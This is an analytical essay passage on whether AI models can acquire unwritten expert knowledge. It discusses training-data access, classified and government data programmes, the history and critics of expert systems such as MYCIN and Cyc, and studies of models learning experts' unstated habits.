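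These figures measure how much text a developer could use to make a model more capable in general, but they don't show whether that text contains a particular missing fact. For example, one dye maker's notebooks might teach a model more about dyeing cloth than a quadrillion private messages. Villalobos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine which datasets would teach economically or scientifically valuable skills.

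### A million times more data?

*Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), a proposal by Andrew Trask and colleagues for the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, gives a much larger estimate. It puts the world's digitised data at 180 to 200 zettabytes, where a zettabyte is a billion terabytes. The largest training set in the records Trask and his colleagues checked, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, had 30 trillion tokens, or about 180 terabytes. The digitised total is about a billion times larger, which is a thousand times the ratio in the title. IFP concludes that AI developers face a problem of access rather than scarcity.

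The comparison is a poor guide to how much useful knowledge developers are missing, because bytes measure storage. One X-ray laser at SLAC, an American national laboratory, can generate up to 40 terabytes a second, according to AZoM's *DOE Genesis Mission Accelerates Scientific Breakthroughs Using Artificial Intelligence*. At that rate, its unprocessed output would match the size of Behemoth's training text in under five seconds and exceed a zettabyte in a year. Global totals may also count the same material many times. Villalobos and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of 33 zettabytes a year, which covered all data "created, captured, or replicated" and did not separate text from video.

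Suppose a factory records a pump's temperature every second, using eight bytes per reading. A year of readings takes up about 250 megabytes, and nearly all of them show the pump working normally. A developer teaching a model about the pump would probably prefer the mechanic's two-kilobyte note explaining why the seal fails in cold weather.

Even if developers could get all recorded data, they could not train a model on it. IFP points out that a training set 10 or 100 times larger would need 10 or 100 times more computing power. By the same reasoning, one a billion times larger would need a billion times more.

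IFP makes a better argument about quality, which is that health records, financial transactions and supply-chain databases are valuable because organisations rely on them and therefore keep checking their accuracy. This must often be true, but General Motors' missing sales figures and the poor records of Fogbank show that organisations can neglect even information they badly need. Accurate records also aren't necessarily useful for training, since a bank's ledger can be accurate and still teach a model nothing about banking that isn't in a textbook.

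According to the IFP proposal, owners who could sell their data often refuse because a buyer receives a copy, can use it for purposes the seller never considered, and may compete with the seller by reselling it. IFP proposes attribution-based control, which would let owners decide which of a model's answers their data may support, and let users decide which sources contribute to the answers they get. For example, a developer could train a separate part of the model on each owner's data, or leave the data in a database the model can query, and pay the owner whenever an answer uses it. Encryption and protected hardware would keep the data hidden from everyone else.

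According to IFP, the scheme's components already exist and would slow computing only about as much as website encryption does. That seems optimistic, since one of them, calculation on data that stays encrypted throughout, is still far slower than ordinary calculation. The scheme would also suit some data owners much better than others. A hospital might share its records if it could do so safely, but a chipmaker would refuse any price it is likely to be offered, because sharing its data would give its competitors better answers.

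### What developers buy and record

Developers have mostly used simpler methods. In the months after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, Meta, Google, Amazon and Apple each paid the picture library Shutterstock for training material, in deals that initially ranged from $25 million to $50 million, according to the Reuters report *Inside Big Tech's underground race to buy AI training data*. Google agreed to pay Reddit $60 million a year, and the New York Times began licensing its content in May 2025, according to andyx's *Stages of data gathering for AI training*. People could already read Reddit and look at Shutterstock's pictures, so such licences mainly settle who may copy the material and do little to uncover knowledge that nobody outside an organisation has seen.

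AI developers can obtain more of this knowledge by paying experts to write it down. A developer might ask a tax accountant to write a realistic assignment, a model answer and a list of mistakes for which she would mark down a junior colleague. Some of what she writes will be relational tacit knowledge, which she could always have explained but had no reason to. Supplying such experts has become a large business, although the figures are uncertain. In *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue writes that Mercor, a three-year-old company in this business, is rumoured to have $2 billion in revenue and a few million people under contract. He expects each additional dataset to become more valuable as models improve, because automating a whole job means covering its rare tasks as well as its common ones.

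IFP describes the gains from paid work as incremental and expensive. Paid work is a poor way to obtain text in bulk. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words in a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. But a developer who wants to know how accountants treat one awkward case needs only a few pages.

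OpenAI has asked contractors for files they produced in past or current jobs. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, it wants the actual document, spreadsheet or code along with the request that led to it, and gives contractors a tool called "Superstar Scrubbing" to remove private and proprietary details. Legal experts warned that this relies on contractors to recognise what is confidential, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI reportedly requests contractors upload past professional work data*. Removing these details also limits what OpenAI can learn, since a properly scrubbed pricing analysis shows how a consultant laid it out but not the client's prices.

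Companies can also record their own staff. In April 2026, Meta told American employees that it would capture their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots to train its AI systems (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta will start tracking employees' screens and keystrokes to train AI*). Meta explained that models were good at coding but still struggled with basics like drop-down menus and keyboard shortcuts. People do these things without thinking, so a recording can capture habits that people wouldn't mention in an interview.

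Mathur (2026) reports in *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* that more than 1,800 employees signed a petition against the programme. They worried that it would collect passwords and immigration documents, and some feared that it would help build their replacements. In June Meta let them pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations, and Meta suspended the programme. By September Meta had not resumed it or explained whether it had trained any models on the data. Meta was technically able to record its employees' activity, but it could not keep the data secure or persuade its staff to accept the recording.

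Former employees have even less say when their company closes. Shanna Johnson, who ran a captioning company called cielo24, sold 13 years of its Slack messages, emails and project records as she was closing it, according to a Forbes article quoted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*. Gizmodo's *Failed Companies Are Selling Old Slack Chats and Email Archives* reports that sellers have received up to hundreds of thousands of dollars for such archives. SimpleClosure, which helped close cielo24, now has a platform for licensing the assets of defunct firms. TechSpot links the demand to AI systems' need for realistic examples of workflows and decisions, and reports that Anthropic's leaders have discussed spending up to $1 billion on training infrastructure of this kind.

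These archives are probably the closest thing to a firm's routines that a developer can buy, since they include the delays, misunderstandings and changes of plan that manuals leave out. But most come from small technology companies that failed. A model that learned how to run a business from them would have seen very little of how a profitable steelworks operates, because a successful steelworks has no need to sell its messages for a few hundred thousand dollars.

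### Models on classified networks

The American military already uses commercial language models on classified material. In February 2026 the only one available on its classified systems was Anthropic's Claude, supplied through the data company Palantir (Axios, *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for all lawful purposes and declared the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon's technology chief told reporters that by September it had moved about 90 per cent of the classified work to other developers' models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). Several of Anthropic's competitors therefore gained access to secret material within months, while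 Anthropic was losing it, for reasons unrelated to what their models could do.

A model running on a classified network reads documents as context and does not store them in its weights. In early 2026 the Pentagon was also discussing whether to let companies train models on such documents. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the training would take place in accredited data centres holding both the data and a copy of the model. The Pentagon would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with security clearance. Officials intended to test first how well models performed when trained on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

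Training would let a model absorb patterns from far more reports than it can read at once, but it would also make secrets harder to separate. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, warned that a trained model might reveal an agent's name to someone in the military not cleared to know it, according to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*. The usual alternative is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the model's context. The News' *Can AI protect classified data?* explains that each analyst can then retrieve only what their job permits. Emily Harding, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that giving models too much sensitive data creates a security threat, while giving them too little makes the tools less effective.

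Security rules can make a model less useful even for unclassified work. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil, the military's platform for unclassified work, did not let the official build agents or connect a model to an inbox.

### What the Genesis Mission opens

The largest American effort to give AI access to unpublished scientific data is the Genesis Mission, which the White House announced in November 2025. The Department of Energy, which runs 17 national laboratories, leads the mission, which aims to double scientific productivity within a decade (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). President Trump's order told the department to compile open data, data from federally funded research and proprietary data (Nuclear News, 2025, *White House to consolidate data and research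 under AI-driven Genesis Mission*). Existing rules on classification, privacy and intellectual property still apply under the order, so they can restrict access to the compiled data (text of the order, govinfo).

In July 2026 the Department of Energy showed a recorded demonstration of the Genesis platform. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that participating laboratories, universities and businesses will be able to sign in once and use the national laboratories' datasets alongside simulation tools and leading AI models. The teams that won awards that month came from 342 institutions. By October the first year's total had reached 297 projects, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The number of projects does not measure how much previously closed data anyone has used.

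The department is also developing a model called Genesis-Science-1 with the AI company Arcee, and in August it invited outsiders to contribute to the training (Bennet, 2026, *DOE Seeks Input for Genesis Mission Initiative to Build Open-Weight AI Models*). It plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone who downloads the model could obtain what it learned from a laboratory's data. Classified work will have to stay separate. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had to rediscover how to make Fogbank, is responsible for the mission's classified work (Jamison, 2026, *The Genesis Mission*).

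Laboratory datasets probably include many experiments that never led to a paper, so training on them would partly correct the bias towards success in published science. But a file of X-ray readings may show that a run went wrong without recording that a student had left the sample out overnight. Unless the laboratories also supply notebooks and messages, a model's training data will still lack much of what the experimenters knew.

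The Genesis Mission covers only part of the government's data. FAI's *The Data Crunch* proposes a "U.S. Data Accelerator", through which officials and private partners would make more federal data available to AI developers in a usable form.

### Secrets that expire and plans nobody has written

The obstacle to getting records whose owners will sell is mainly money, and the sums reported so far are small for the largest AI companies. Privacy law is a firmer barrier, though a government can change it or make exceptions. Rival firms won't license their best trade secrets, and foreign governments won't license their classified files, so developers could get this information only through espionage, by people or AI agents, or by working it out independently. Even stolen information may not be enough, as Soviet scientists found when they worked from Fuchs's description of the bomb.

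AI companies may not need outsiders' records to train systems for AI research, the work that matters most to them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* divides future progress into three phases. In the first, AI systems catch up with people at AI research. In the second, they improve very rapidly at that research inside a data centre, though perhaps much more slowly at economic tasks far removed from it. In the third, they become expert in thousands of fields across the economy by learning from each field's own data. This is a forecast, but the order makes sense because AI companies already own the records of their own experiments. Lack of access to records held by hospitals and steelworks could therefore delay the third phase without preventing the second.

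Whether a delay matters depends partly on how quickly the information goes out of date. A description of a warhead may remain useful for decades, but a competitor's bid is useful only until the client opens the bids, and a convoy's route only until the convoy arrives. Training is a poor way to give a model such short-lived secrets because they may expire before the training run ends. Letting the model look them up works better, but someone needs access to the rival's files at the right moment, and a rival who suspects a leak can change the bid or the route.

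Even complete access to records would leave gaps. A government's war plans set out what its forces could do, often for several contingencies that its leaders hope to avoid. The plans may not show which one the leaders will choose, because the leaders may not have decided. A chief executive who is thinking of abandoning a product may tell nobody for a month, while her staff keep adding launch schedules to the company's files. An AI system that had read all those files might predict the launch more confidently than an outsider who had read none.

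## Why did expert systems run short of expertise, and what did their critics conclude?

The obvious way to get knowledge that nobody has written down is to ask the people who have it. AI researchers did this for more than twenty years, starting in the mid-1960s. They interviewed chemists, doctors and engineers, turned the answers into rules, and wrote programs called expert systems that applied the rules to new cases. Some performed as well as specialists, but the rules took a long time to collect and a great deal of work to keep up to date. Several critics saw a more basic problem, because they thought most expertise does not consist of rules.

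### A rule and a chain

A team at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on serious infections. It eventually had about 500 rules. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* (van Melle, 1978) prints one of them in full. The rule is roughly that if an organism is Gram-negative (it does not hold the violet dye in a standard laboratory stain), is rod-shaped and grows without oxygen, there is suggestive evidence (0.6) that it is *Bacteroides*.

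The 0.6 is a certainty factor, a number between −1 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). It is not a probability, although the team loosely based the idea on probability theory. The expert who supplied a rule also supplied its certainty factor. In an early version of the program, anyone entering a new rule had to rate its certainty on a scale of 1 to 10.

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked up every rule that could bear on the organism's identity and checked each rule's conditions. If a condition was unresolved, it tried other rules that could settle it, and prompted the doctor for the answer if those failed. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) gives an example in which one rule feeds another. Rule 27 could establish, with a certainty of 0.8, that an organism was facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen.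 Rule 37 applied if the organism was facultative, Gram-negative and rod-shaped, and the patient had not caught the infection in hospital. It then established, with a certainty of 0.8, that the organism belonged to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*.

MYCIN multiplied the certainty of a rule's weakest condition by the rule's own certainty factor. If the other three facts were certain, the chain gave 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If a separate rule supported the same conclusion at 0.5, MYCIN added half of the gap between 0.64 and 1, giving 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.82.

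A doctor who wondered about the reason for MYCIN's question about the hospital could type WHY and see Rule 37. Typing HOW then brought up Rule 27. Feigenbaum, who led the Stanford research programme, thought no doctor would have accepted the system without these explanations.

The part of the program that applied the rules contained no medicine, so the team could replace the rules about infections with 55 about lung disease to make a new system called PUFF. Feigenbaum concluded that an expert system's power came mainly from its knowledge and only secondarily from its method of reasoning. He drew an example from the team's older system, DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from the readings of a mass spectrometer, an instrument that breaks molecules apart and weighs the pieces. For one compound, rules about mass spectrometry alone would have left more than 1.25 million possible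 structures. When the team added some simple rules about a second instrument, only the correct structure remained.

### Interviewing the experts

The interviewers called themselves knowledge engineers. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter from the MYCIN team's book about the project, describes their work as a dialogue that began slowly, because the engineer had to learn enough of the subject to ask sensible questions and the expert had to learn what the program could use. Getting the expert to lay out the basic concepts was the hardest part. The rules then came fairly quickly, and a long period of correction followed. In each round, the expert suggested a rule, the engineer entered it and ran old cases to check that it had not broken anything, and the expert tried new cases until something went wrong.

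The rules were harder to write separately than the team had hoped. Some experts could not decide how certain a new rule was without seeing similar rules, because they could only judge a score of 0.6 by comparing it with others, such as 0.4 or 0.9. They also needed to know how the program would use what they wrote. The team built a tool called TEIRESIAS that helped an expert trace a wrong diagnosis back to the faulty step in the reasoning, but the infectious disease specialists never used the whole program routinely.

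Feigenbaum described the acquisition of knowledge as "the bottleneck problem" in building systems for practical use. He thought much of what experts know is private because they are unable to share it, even when they are willing. The expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing". This is close to Polanyi's slogan, but Feigenbaum was more optimistic, because he believed a second person could uncover this knowledge by patiently watching the expert work through many specific problems.

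PUFF supports him. According to Feigenbaum, no medical textbook recorded its 55 rules. The engineers extracted them from one lung specialist using 100 cases, which took less than 50 hours of his time and less than 20 person-weeks of theirs. On 150 new cases, PUFF's diagnoses agreed with the specialist's roughly 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on how strictly the engineers defined a match. Gaps and contradictions in the rules sometimes surprised the specialist, which suggests that he had not been fully aware of his own knowledge.

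MYCIN did well in a harder test. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared ten prescriptions for each of ten difficult cases of meningitis. One came from MYCIN, one was the treatment the patient had actually received, and the others came from seven Stanford doctors and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions judged the prescriptions without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They accepted 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions, an average of 55.5 per cent from the five Stanford faculty members (range 42.5 to 62.5), and 30 per cent from the student. MYCIN's prescriptions covered every treatable infection.

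MYCIN beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases are very few. The more important limitation here is that MYCIN and the human prescribers all worked from written summaries. Someone had already examined the patient, noticed what seemed important and put it into words, so the test left out the part of a doctor's work that is hardest to write down. The team had intended to try MYCIN on hospital wards but retired its knowledge of infections in 1978 without doing so, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the team's book.

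According to the same chapter, such a system suits problems with a fixed list of possible answers, data from a single point in time, and cases that can all be described with a limited vocabulary. MYCIN, for instance, had 120 organisms to choose from. The chapter adds that MYCIN's rules did not distinguish a cause from a coincidence. "Streptomycin can cause deafness" had the same form as a chance finding that left-handed patients at one hospital had more *E. coli* infections, so the program had no way to determine which would still hold somewhere else.

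### XCON and Cyc

XCON, the best-known commercial expert system, took a customer's order for a VAX computer from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) and worked out which cabinets, cables and other components to supply. DEC had already failed to write a conventional program for the job. By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*.

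However, *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, 1987) reports that XCON grew to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week. XCON still performed well, but it was becoming so hard to change that DEC developed a new programming language for its successor. Almost all of the knowledge in XCON's rules could be put into words, since it concerned which parts fit together. The rules were hard to maintain because this knowledge changed quickly and because an engineer might have to check many other rules before altering one.

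The computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc in 1984 because he thought expert systems failed outside their specialities for lack of common sense. A medical program might lack the information, for example, that a man can't be pregnant or that a patient can't be older than his mother. Lenat's team set out to enter such knowledge by hand until the program could learn the rest by reading ordinary text. After 40 years it still could not do this, though it had 25 million entries, according to the publisher's announcement of a book on AI by the computer scientist Peter Denning, *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach*.

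Denning thinks Cyc's failure confirms that much of what makes people experts cannot be stated as propositions. But Cyc is also evidence for a different explanation, since somebody managed to state each of its 25 million entries. Perhaps common sense can be stated piece by piece but has no end, or perhaps the entries were adequate and the program was bad at finding the right ones. The project's failure does not show which of these problems was decisive.

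### What the critics argued

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had predicted something like Cyc's difficulties in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). One of his examples was betting on horses. A bettor normally considers the horse's age, past races, jockey and competition. But the horse might be allergic to a weed growing beside the track, or the jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner. A person who learned either fact would see that it mattered. To do the same, a program would need to know about allergies, quarrels and almost everything else. It would then have to search all of this for whatever affected the race, because nobody who entered a fact about allergies would have thought to label it relevant to betting.

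Dreyfus argued that giving the program rules for picking out relevant facts does not help, because it would need further rules to tell when those rules applied. This regress is much the same as Ryle's. On Dreyfus's account, people escape it because they are always already in a situation, rather than starting with neutral facts. Their bodies, needs and culture form a background against which some things stand out. A program has no such background, so adding facts makes its problem worse by giving it more to search.

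In *Mind over Machine* (1986), Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, a specialist in operations research, described five stages in acquiring expertise. A novice driver follows fixed rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An advanced beginner also uses cues that are hard to define, such as the sound of the engine. A competent driver chooses a goal and plans how to reach it. A proficient driver approaching a wet bend senses that the car is going too fast, then decides whether to brake. An expert lifts off the accelerator without deliberating.

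If this is right, an expert who tells a knowledge engineer her rules is giving the ones she learned as a beginner rather than describing what she does now, and a program that follows them will be no better than a competent human. To show that experts can do without conscious analysis, the brothers had an international chess master, Julio Kaplan, play very fast games while adding up numbers read to him at about one a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The experiment involved only one player, and he may have been using rules unconsciously. But the MYCIN team had noticed a similar problem in its own work. *Knowledge Engineering* warns that the vocabulary an expert uses with a novice is probably inadequate for solving problems at a high level.

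Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox, criticised the idea that people carry out plans the way a computer runs a program. Someone about to canoe through rapids may plan to keep left and then pass between two rocks, but once in the water she responds to the current as it comes. The plan puts her in a good position to use her skills; it does not contain them. *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) describes how Suchman filmed pairs of people using a photocopier with a computerised help system. The system inferred what they were doing by matching their actions to a stored plan, but it could detect only a few actions, such as pressing a button. It could not pick up their discussion of what a puzzling instruction meant. If they repeated a step because something had gone wrong, the system could treat this as the start of a new job and display instructions that made matters worse.

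Collins's objection was more about society than the body. In *Artificial Experts* (1990), he argued that machines seem more capable than they are because people repair their mistakes without noticing. A calculator converts five feet nine inches to 175.26 centimetres, but a person entering her height on a form writes 175, because she knows from living among other people how precisely people measure height. Collins accepted that machines can take over actions that people want to perform the same way every time. He thought that other actions depend on what he later called collective tacit knowledge, and that a machine with no social life could not acquire it.

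### Learning from examples

These arguments have little bearing on a machine that learns its own rules. Feigenbaum's paper already described one, META-DENDRAL, which compared molecules of known structure with their mass spectrometer readings and searched for rules that connected the two. It recreated rules that the team had previously got from experts, and found new ones for a family of molecules that chemists had not fully worked out. A major chemistry journal published the new rules. META-DENDRAL could still only produce rules in a form that the team had chosen in advance.

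Neural networks removed that requirement. To train one to recognise dogs, a developer uses much the same method as for a language model, but with pictures that people have labelled. Those people have to recognise a dog, but they don't have to explain how they do it. In a 2012 competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, programs could make five guesses for each photograph. A network trained on about 1.2 million photographs missed the right category with all five guesses 15.3 per cent of the time, against 26.2 per cent for the best rival. Four years later AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. Go players often can't explain why a good move looks right, but AlphaGo could learn from records of their games and from playing against itself.

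The economist David Autor had named the old obstacle in 2014, in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*. Computers had taken over much bookkeeping and repetitive factory work because programmers could write down the steps. They had made much less progress with managing people or cleaning rooms, since nobody could write down how to do those jobs. Autor thought engineers could get round this by simplifying the surroundings so that a machine needed less judgement, or by letting it learn from examples. He was sceptical about how far learning from examples would go, because he found the results erratic.

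In *Polanyi's Revenge and AI's New Romance with Tacit Knowledge* (2021), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati described the opposite problem, arguing that researchers had become so attached to learning from data that they were making machines learn things people could simply have told them. A doctor who wanted MYCIN to avoid a drug in patients with a certain allergy could have a rule added that afternoon and check that it worked. A trained network has no place to insert such a rule, so a developer has to supply examples of the desired behaviour and train the network again, with no guarantee that it will learn the intended lesson. The network's answers are also much harder to explain, since it contains nothing as readable as Rule 37.

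Kambhampati wrote this before chatbots became popular. People can now give a language model instructions in ordinary English, which removes much of the inconvenience. But an instruction in the context only makes some outputs more likely, whereas a MYCIN rule took effect every time its conditions held. If a hospital wants to be certain that the model never prescribes penicillin to an allergic patient, it is better off with a conventional program that checks the model's prescriptions against the patient's record. That check is a hand-written rule, as in MYCIN, so it is possible only when someone can state the rule.

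### How well have the critics' claims held up?

The critics were right that hand-written rules would not lead to general intelligence. XCON and Cyc both had problems as they grew, and the systems that later learned to see and converse did not use such rules. But the Dreyfus brothers went too far in claiming that experts' rules could produce only competence. MYCIN and PUFF performed at the level of specialists on narrow problems with tidy inputs. Machines could also use search in place of human intuition. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second.

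Hubert Dreyfus was wrong about which tasks computers would be unable to do. In 1972 he sorted intelligent activities into four classes and thought digital computers could not perform the fourth, which included translating everyday language and recognising varied or distorted patterns. Machines now do both well enough for hundreds of millions of people to rely on them. He had good reasons to think that nobody could write out the rules for these tasks, but that did not mean a computer could not do them. The explicit rules used to train a neural network specify how to adjust numbers and contain nothing about French grammar or the shape of a dog.

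The kind of common sense that Cyc was meant to supply has also proved easier for machines to learn than for people to enter by hand. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed testing it with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." A reader must work out what "it" refers to, and the answer changes if "big" becomes "small". By 2019 language models got more than 90 per cent of such questions right. A later review, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, whose authors included the prominent sceptics Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus, accepted that machines had beaten the test but denied that this meant they had common sense. Some of their success may come from statistical associations between words. Even so, the models seem to find the relevant fact without the search through a labelled store that Dreyfus thought a computer would need.

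Dreyfus later recognised that neural networks avoided his objection to rules. In the 1992 edition of his book, he asked instead whether they would generalise as people do. He repeated a story, possibly apocryphal, about a network that seemed to have learned to spot tanks in photographs of woodland. It had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones, because the photographs with tanks were taken on different days from those without. He thought a network might not see the similarities we do unless it had a body and needs like ours. For example, people understand chairs partly because their knees bend and their legs get tired.

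This question about embodiment is still open. Language models can discuss chairs sensibly without having bodies, so a learner evidently doesn't need its own body to pick up much of what people know about sitting. But the models learned this from the writing of people who do have bodies. They may be relying on the results of human experience, in which case they could be weaker wherever people haven't written those results down. Handling physical objects is a separate problem that robots have to solve.

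Suchman's argument still holds as a point about information, because a machine can't respond to what it doesn't detect. This is true even of a present-day model, though it is much better than her photocopier at revising a plan when something goes wrong and, with a microphone, can follow a conversation between two puzzled users. Collins's claim is harder to judge. In the 1990s he proposed testing machines by having them edit a passage full of confusions such as "write" for "rite", which he thought would require a socialised user of the language. Language models now do this routinely. Either they have acquired some collective tacit knowledge from text, or the task needed less of it than Collins supposed. He could also point out that users still silently correct much of what the models produce.

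### Denning's restatement

Denning (2026), in *Turing's Mistake*, revives the critics' case against current systems. He disputes Alan Turing's 1950 assumption that intelligence can exist without a body and therefore in software. *True human-level AI may be forever out of reach* summarises the argument. Denning lists five kinds of tacit knowledge that machine learning does not capture: common sense, everyday dealings with people and surroundings, feelings and perceptions, skilled performance, and social and historical culture. He argues that a computer can process only what someone has encoded in a physical form, and that tacit knowledge is hard to encode because nobody knows how the body holds it or what to measure. He concludes that language models manipulate words without access to their meanings.

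The weak step in the argument is from "nobody can describe it" to "nobody can encode it". A virtuoso violinist can't explain how she plays, but a microphone can record the sound and sensors can record the movement of her bow. The recordings may miss something essential, such as the pressure of a finger, but better sensors might capture it. A network trained on recordings could learn regularities that the violinist has never put into words, as image classifiers did with dogs. Denning also argues that a robot could not grasp how she feels while playing. That may be true, but it would limit what the robot can do only if the robot needed that feeling to play well.

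Denning also predicts that larger language models will not achieve the aim of Turing's test, which he describes as showing machine thought that people cannot distinguish from human thought. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had already published a relevant experiment in 2025. Participants held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, they chose it 73 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent without those instructions. They chose ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time, so five minutes of chat is not a demanding test. Denning's prediction is hard to check, because he does not accept that imitation can prove intelligence and so would presumably not count a better imitation as evidence against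 it.

Denning thinks neural networks form tacit knowledge of their own, a possibility earlier critics did not need to consider. People can't read this knowledge, just as the networks can't read ours. If he is right, a computer can hold knowledge that nobody has stated, and the remaining dispute is whether that knowledge is right for a given task. He expects networks of AI agents to fall short of general human intelligence but still cause severe problems, partly because they miss what people leave unsaid when they give instructions. He considers this a greater threat than a takeover by superintelligent machines.

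## Can a model infer from text and records what experts never spelled out?

Knowledge engineers could collect only what experts managed to say. But experts also leave records of what they do, such as prescriptions, replies to customers and corrections of pupils' work. A model that learns to predict those records may pick up rules that the experts follow but have never stated.

### A rule in a table of decisions

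Suppose a clinic's written policy is that patients with a temperature of 39°C or more see a doctor at once and everyone else waits. The nurses at the front desk make these decisions:

| Patient | Age | Temperature (°C) | Pulse (beats per minute) | Nurse's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34 | 39.4 | 96 | Doctor now |
| B | 29 | 38.2 | 88 | Wait |
| C | 78 | 37.1 | 116 | Doctor now |
| D | 81 | 37.3 | 74 | Wait |
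| E | 42 | 37.0 | 118 | Wait |
| F | 74 | 36.8 | 121 | Doctor now |

Under the policy, C and F should have waited. Neither age nor a fast pulse alone explains the exceptions, because D is 81 and waited, and E had a fast pulse and waited. But patients who are over 70 and have a fast pulse go straight in. Older people can be seriously ill without a high temperature, and the nurses may have learned this from experience without mentioning it to anyone.

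A model can learn this rule without anyone suggesting it. If the model starts by relying on the policy, it might give the nurse's decision about C a probability of 0.05, for a penalty of −ln 0.05, or about 3.0. If training adjusts the model to give that decision a probability of 0.9 for patients over 70 with a fast pulse, the penalty falls to about 0.1. Over thousands of records, a model that captures the nurses' real habits gets a lower total penalty than one that captures the policy. If one nurse responds to a fast pulse and another to breathlessness, the model can learn from both.

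Six records aren't enough to identify the rule, though. "Over 70 with a temperature below 37.2" fits them equally well, and the clinic would need a patient such as a 79-year-old with a low temperature and a slow pulse to tell the two rules apart. Training on medical textbooks gives a model a basis for choosing the pulse rule, so broad training may reduce the number of records it needs.

Predicting decisions is also different from making good ones. If night nurses send almost everyone straight in because the waiting room is empty, the model will learn that the time of day matters. To learn which decisions were right, it needs to know what happened to the patients.

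Some decisions depend on information missing from the table. Suppose nurses see ten patients with identical entries and send only the seven whose skin looks grey straight in. Without a record of skin colour, the best the model can do is give each patient a 0.7 probability of going straight in, for an average penalty of about 0.61. More rows of the same kind wouldn't reduce that penalty.

### Do good workers' habits spread?

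Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied a tool whose training records included outcomes. A large American software company gave it to customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small firms' technical questions in online chats. The tool's developer had fine-tuned a version of OpenAI's GPT on past chats, labeled by whether the agent solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company considered the agent a top performer. Top agents often ask more questions before settling on a diagnosis, for example, and the tool could learn this from the chats without anyone writing it down. During a new chat, it suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents, but agents could ignore it.

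The study, published in a leading economics journal in 2025, covers 5,172 agents and about three million chats. Agents got the tool at different times, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, because only two people ran the training sessions and the company had bought a limited number of licences. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's work after they got the tool with the change over the same months among agents who didn't have it. Managers chose who got it first, which could have distorted the comparison, but the results were similar for 22 agents who had received it in an earlier randomised pilot.

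Before getting the tool, agents solved an average of 1.97 problems an hour. The tool raised that by 0.30, or 15 per cent. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 per cent, while the most skilled fifth solved problems no faster and the quality of their chats fell slightly. New agents with the tool solved 2.5 problems an hour after two months, a rate that agents without it took eight to ten months to reach.

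We would expect this pattern if the tool passed on what the best agents already did. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found other signs that it did. Agents followed about 38 per cent of the suggestions on average, and those who followed the most gained more than twice as much as those who followed the fewest. When the tool occasionally broke down, agents who had used it for only a month were hardly faster than before they had it, but those who had used it for three months still finished chats faster. Only agents who had followed its suggestions closely kept this gain, so they had probably learned from it. These estimates are imprecise because breakdowns were rare and may not have happened at typical times.

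Brynjolfsson and colleagues also measured how similar agents' chats were, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. Among agents using the tool, the similarity between the most and least skilled rose from 0.55 to 0.61, and the less skilled agents changed their wording more. The researchers call this result only suggestive. Agents who take suggestions from the same tool will probably sound more alike even if the suggestions don't reflect what the best agents do.

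It is also unclear how much of the 15 per cent came from unwritten knowledge. The tool improved agents' English, and its links saved them from searching the company's documents while a customer waited. Time savings were greatest for moderately rare problems (14 per cent, against about 10 per cent for the most common), where an agent is most likely to need a document. The tool therefore spread some written knowledge as well, and the study does not separate the two.

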